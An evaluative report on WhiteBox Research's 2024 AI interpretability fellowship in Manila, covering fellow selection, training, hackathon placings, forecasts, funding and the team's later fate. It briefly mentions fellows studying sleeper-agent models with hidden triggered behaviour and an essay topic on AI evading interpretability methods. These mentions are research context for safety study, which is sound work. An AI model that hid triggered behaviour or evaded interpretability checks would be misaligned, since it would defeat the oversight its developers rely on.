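WhiteBox ran its first AI Interpretability Fellowship in Manila from 24 February to 31 August 2024. The fellowship was free, part-time and in person. It began with a training phase called the Trials and ended with three months of guided research called the Proving Ground. Thirteen people started the Trials, and ten went on to the Proving Ground.

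### How the team chose the fellows

The team spent about a month publicising the fellowship. WhiteBox Research reported 53 applicants, above its goal of 50. Around 27 people had attended its online discussion on planning a career in the age of AI, and four of them later won places in the fellowship.

Applicants went through three stages. In the first, they solved Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that distinguishes two sets of pictures. They also answered essay questions on two posts about alignment, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the motives a trained model might have, and one by Lee Sharkey on how an AI system might evade interpretability methods. In the second stage, they solved coding problems that were tricky even with help from GPT-4. The third stage was an unstructured interview modelled on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast.

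The founders had said they would select for motivation first and ability second, but the puzzles and coding problems mostly tested ability. The essays probably tested both, since applicants had to work through unfamiliar reading to answer them. The 13 fellows were 18 to 26 years old, with an average of 21, and included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

WhiteBox turned away some people who knew more about machine learning, because it preferred less experienced applicants with high potential. As a result, Tan expected the Trials to cover more of the prerequisites than a course like ARENA would. He thought the fellows might not get further into interpretability itself until the research phase, when they were supposed to attempt open problems.

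### What the fellows did in the Trials

Fellows committed 10 to 15 hours a week, most of it in an eight-hour session every Saturday. The Trials lasted eleven weeks, compared with the eight in the 2023 plan. WhiteBox offered 10,000 pesos, about $178, to each person who completed the whole fellowship.

By the summer the team was revising the exercises and automating the marking so that fellows would get feedback faster. This was important because mastery learning works only if trainees soon find out what they have not understood.

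Near the end, the fellows held their own two-day hackathon using TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models. The winning team reproduced an earlier study of how GPT-2 predicts "an", then used its methods to study how a model predicts "has" or "have". This is a good exercise for beginners because the earlier study gives them an example of a sound result, and they don't have to do the harder work of finding their own question and method.

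### The results and the 2023 goals

The founders had wanted 10 to 15 trainees and would have considered the fellowship a failure if five or fewer finished. They comfortably met that goal for the training phase.

The founders had also wanted fellows to place at least third in an interpretability hackathon or another competition of equal standing. In late May, four fellows advised by Reynoso came third in a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and won $300. The hackathon was about evaluations, which test a model's behaviour from the outside, and the fellows' project measured how well models refuse dangerous questions. The founders could still reasonably count the result towards their goal. It is good evidence that the fellows could finish a small safety project in a weekend, but weaker evidence that they had learned interpretability.

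Earlier in May, a team of three won first place and $1,000 in Apart Research's hackathon on AI and democracy. The organisers' announcement, *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024), confirms that the team was among four winners out of 23 entries. Its members were Ivan Enclonar, a fellow; Reynoso, his teacher; and Lexley Villasis, whom WhiteBox did not list as a fellow. The project was closer to interpretability than the other one, but it was only partly a result of the fellowship because only Enclonar was a trainee.

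Another goal was three to five research posts on a shared blog, good enough for specialists to endorse. WhiteBox did not mention any such posts in its 2024 updates or in the funding proposal it wrote that summer. Tan had already lowered expectations that spring, when he wrote that the team did not expect fellows to produce immediately useful research by the end of the programme and was using the open problems mainly to make them practise the fundamentals.

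The founders' most important goal was to produce at least three people who could do serious interpretability research. Apart Research invited all five fellows who had placed in its hackathons to do research at its Apart Lab later in the year. The invitations were promising, but they were based on weekend projects, and the fellows had yet to do the research.

Ten of the 13 fellows answered a survey after the Trials, and their average likelihood of recommending the training was 9.5 out of 10. On average, they said that becoming an AI safety or interpretability researcher had gone from something they felt neutral about to one of their top three career plans. The three who did not answer may have been less happy, and fellows can like a course that teaches them too little. But the answers support one of Araujo's reasons for backing the project, which was that he thought interpretability got people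 interested in AI safety.

### A smaller founding team and outside mentors

Tahimic left in the spring of 2024, before the research phase in which he and Urzo were meant to advise the trainees. Reynoso took on more of the work, and WhiteBox extended his contract to August at 0.5 FTE. By the middle of the year Urzo was strategy director, Tan was operations director and Reynoso was programs associate. Together they worked 2.5 FTE, more than the 1.9 the founders had planned for.

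The team also found three outside mentors: Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng. It had asked for mentors who could meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week. Most fellows could therefore ask a researcher questions directly, whereas under the 2023 plan their questions would have gone only through the founders. This partly addressed Yadav and Araujo's doubts about supervision, although 45 minutes a week is not much for a beginner working alone.

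Six of the ten fellows in the Proving Ground worked alone, each on one of Neel Nanda's concrete open problems. Two others interned on an Apart Research project that tested AI systems for dangerous hacking abilities. The last two studied sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the features that superposition packs into the same neurons.

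The programme was therefore broader than the founders' first proposal, which was exclusively about interpretability. Tan had said fellows could work on related projects that let them practise the fundamentals, partly because promising researchers often have strong views about what to work on. The team was also considering training some people in evaluations the following year, because demand for that work was high.

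### What the team expected to happen next

In mid-2024 WhiteBox Research published forecasts for its main goals. Three people each estimated the probability of success, and the team took the plain average.

| Goal | June to December 2024 | January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve, or make substantial progress on, concrete open problems | 54% for at least four, by the end of September | 55% for at least eight more |
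| Fellows gain an AI safety research fellowship, job or grant of at least 0.5 FTE | 75% for at least one | 65% for at least two more |
| Fellows spend ten hours a week or more on alignment study or interpretability projects | 79% for at least four | 89% for at least four more |

The 2025 forecasts were conditional on the team having met the matching goal for 2024. Added together, the 2024 forecasts gave an expected total of about two goals met out of three.

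The first goal was the hardest. Only six fellows were attempting open problems, so four of them would have had to succeed within about four months, unless someone solved more than one. "Substantial progress" meant work at least as rigorous as the study of "an" that the hackathon winners had reproduced.

Others had been working through Nanda's list slowly. On Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, one user opened *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) when the list showed existing work on 12 problems. The market resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems, at the start of 2025. Four problems would have been a quarter of the problems added in those 17 months. Some researchers may never have recorded their work on the list, but 54% still looks optimistic for people who had just finished an introductory course.

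The second goal had become easier since the spring, when the team wanted at least one fellow to enter a full-time research fellowship such as MATS. By the summer, a half-time place was enough, and the fellow did not have to publish anything. The team first put its chance of meeting this goal at 52%, then raised it to 75% after the Apart Lab invitations. The team would count a place only if the fellow would not have won it without WhiteBox, which is the right standard but hard to check.

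In his final reports on the Manifund money, Tan linked to a retrospective on the first fellowship but did not give the results for these goals. It is unconfirmed how the forecasts resolved, including in the Manifold markets the team opened on its 2024 goals, and how many fellows completed the Proving Ground (the team was aiming for at least seven). It is also unclear whether anyone reached the research standard the founders had in mind in 2023.

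### Money for a second fellowship

WhiteBox wanted $136,240 to run a second fellowship and pay for 3.75 full-time-equivalent staff over nine months. Its minimum was $86,400, for 2.75 full-time-equivalent staff over eight months. Meta Charity Funders rejected its application, and it received no interest from the Nonlinear Network, another group of donors. Two weeks before the first fellowship ended, the team still had no major funding for the second. Fourteen donations on Manifund came to $2,005, which went towards September salaries.

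According to Tan, the Long-Term Future Fund then approved $93,200 in September 2024, enough for the smaller version of the second fellowship. The fund's grant database instead lists $86,400, the minimum WhiteBox had requested, and a separate grant of $10,120. Tan also wrote that two grants from the fund helped pay for the first fellowship, so the $10,120 may be the second of those.

This would still leave a $6,800 gap between Tan's figure and the database. The team had sought $92,300 in the spring, so Tan may have remembered that number and swapped two digits. The fund may also have given more than the minimum. The forecasts had assumed full funding for the second fellowship, and it is debatable whether the smaller budget met that condition.

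WhiteBox also had a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project without its own charitable status. WhiteBox describes itself on its donation page as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, so donors in the United States can deduct their gifts from tax.

The team planned to hold the second fellowship from about October 2024 to March 2025. Tan later reported that it was under way, but its results are also unconfirmed. WhiteBox also continued to hold public events. One October, probably in 2024, it invited Ayrton San Joaquin, a Filipino who helped write AI safety standards, to give a talk called *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*. Thirty-six people attended in Manila or online.

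### Whether WhiteBox still operates

WhiteBox has probably stopped running programmes, though no announcement of its closure is known. The smaller budget would have lasted until April 2025, and the team had rented its office until May. It had hoped to open a third fellowship to people across Southeast Asia in June 2025, but there is no sign that it took place. The donation page still describes WhiteBox in the present tense, but the page is undated and its photograph is from 2024.

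At least two of the last three team members have moved on. Tan now works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he helps other organisations find people to work on AI. He writes that WhiteBox "aimed" to develop researchers, but he may use the past tense only because he left, so it doesn't show whether the project continued without him. It is not clear what Urzo does now.

Reynoso rose to learning director before he left. AI Safety Diliman credits him with designing WhiteBox's interpretability curriculum and mentoring fellows in the Philippines and across the Asia-Pacific region, so the project may have reached people outside Manila after all. He then became a research fellow at Pivotal Research, working on interpretability methods for large language models. His fellowship does not count towards the founders' goals because he was a teacher at WhiteBox, not a trainee. But Araujo had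 hoped that running the programme would develop the people who ran it, and Reynoso is the clearest example.

### AI Safety Diliman and the turn to governance

AI Safety Diliman is a newer group at the University of the Philippines Diliman that trains people early in their careers for alignment research or AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions that control how people build and use AI. It has its own backers, including Kairos, a field-building nonprofit, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, its fiscal sponsor. Its president, Villasis, won the democracy hackathon with Reynoso and Enclonar, and Reynoso spoke at the group's introductory event. These people make it a successor to WhiteBox, but there is no evidence that it took over the organisation or its fellowship.

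The group also makes a different case for working in the Philippines, arguing that the country imports AI systems whose training it cannot control and then has to deal with biased hiring software, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses the local context. WhiteBox had argued mainly that Manila was cheap and its talent neglected, which would also be true of many other cities. Philippine law and politics are a better reason to be in Manila in particular, because people who live there know the institutions and can meet the officials.

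The first participants in the group's AI Governance Accelerator had projects to present by May 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) described three of them. One tested whether language models' answers about the impeachment of Sara Duterte favored one side, and whether the answers changed with the wording or language of the question. Another involved workshops with outsourcing workers about AI tools that monitor them and set their targets. The third looked at how to turn safety principles into enforceable law.

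The accelerator trains legislative staffers and other policy workers, according to *Fiel Aquino*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's biography of a researcher who works with AI Safety Diliman and another local group, Safe AI Philippines. The biography credits several participants with bringing public-interest oversight to the House of Representatives' committee on information and communications technology and to a defence policy group. Biographies like this usually rely on information from their subjects, and this one does not name the participants or show how much the training changed their work.

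Safe AI Philippines was also recruiting for the field in 2026. Its co-founder Jan Llenzl Dagohoy spoke at the University of the Philippines Intelligent Systems Center's August webinar, *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance* (2026), about the gaps in the country's work on AI and the reasons to join it.
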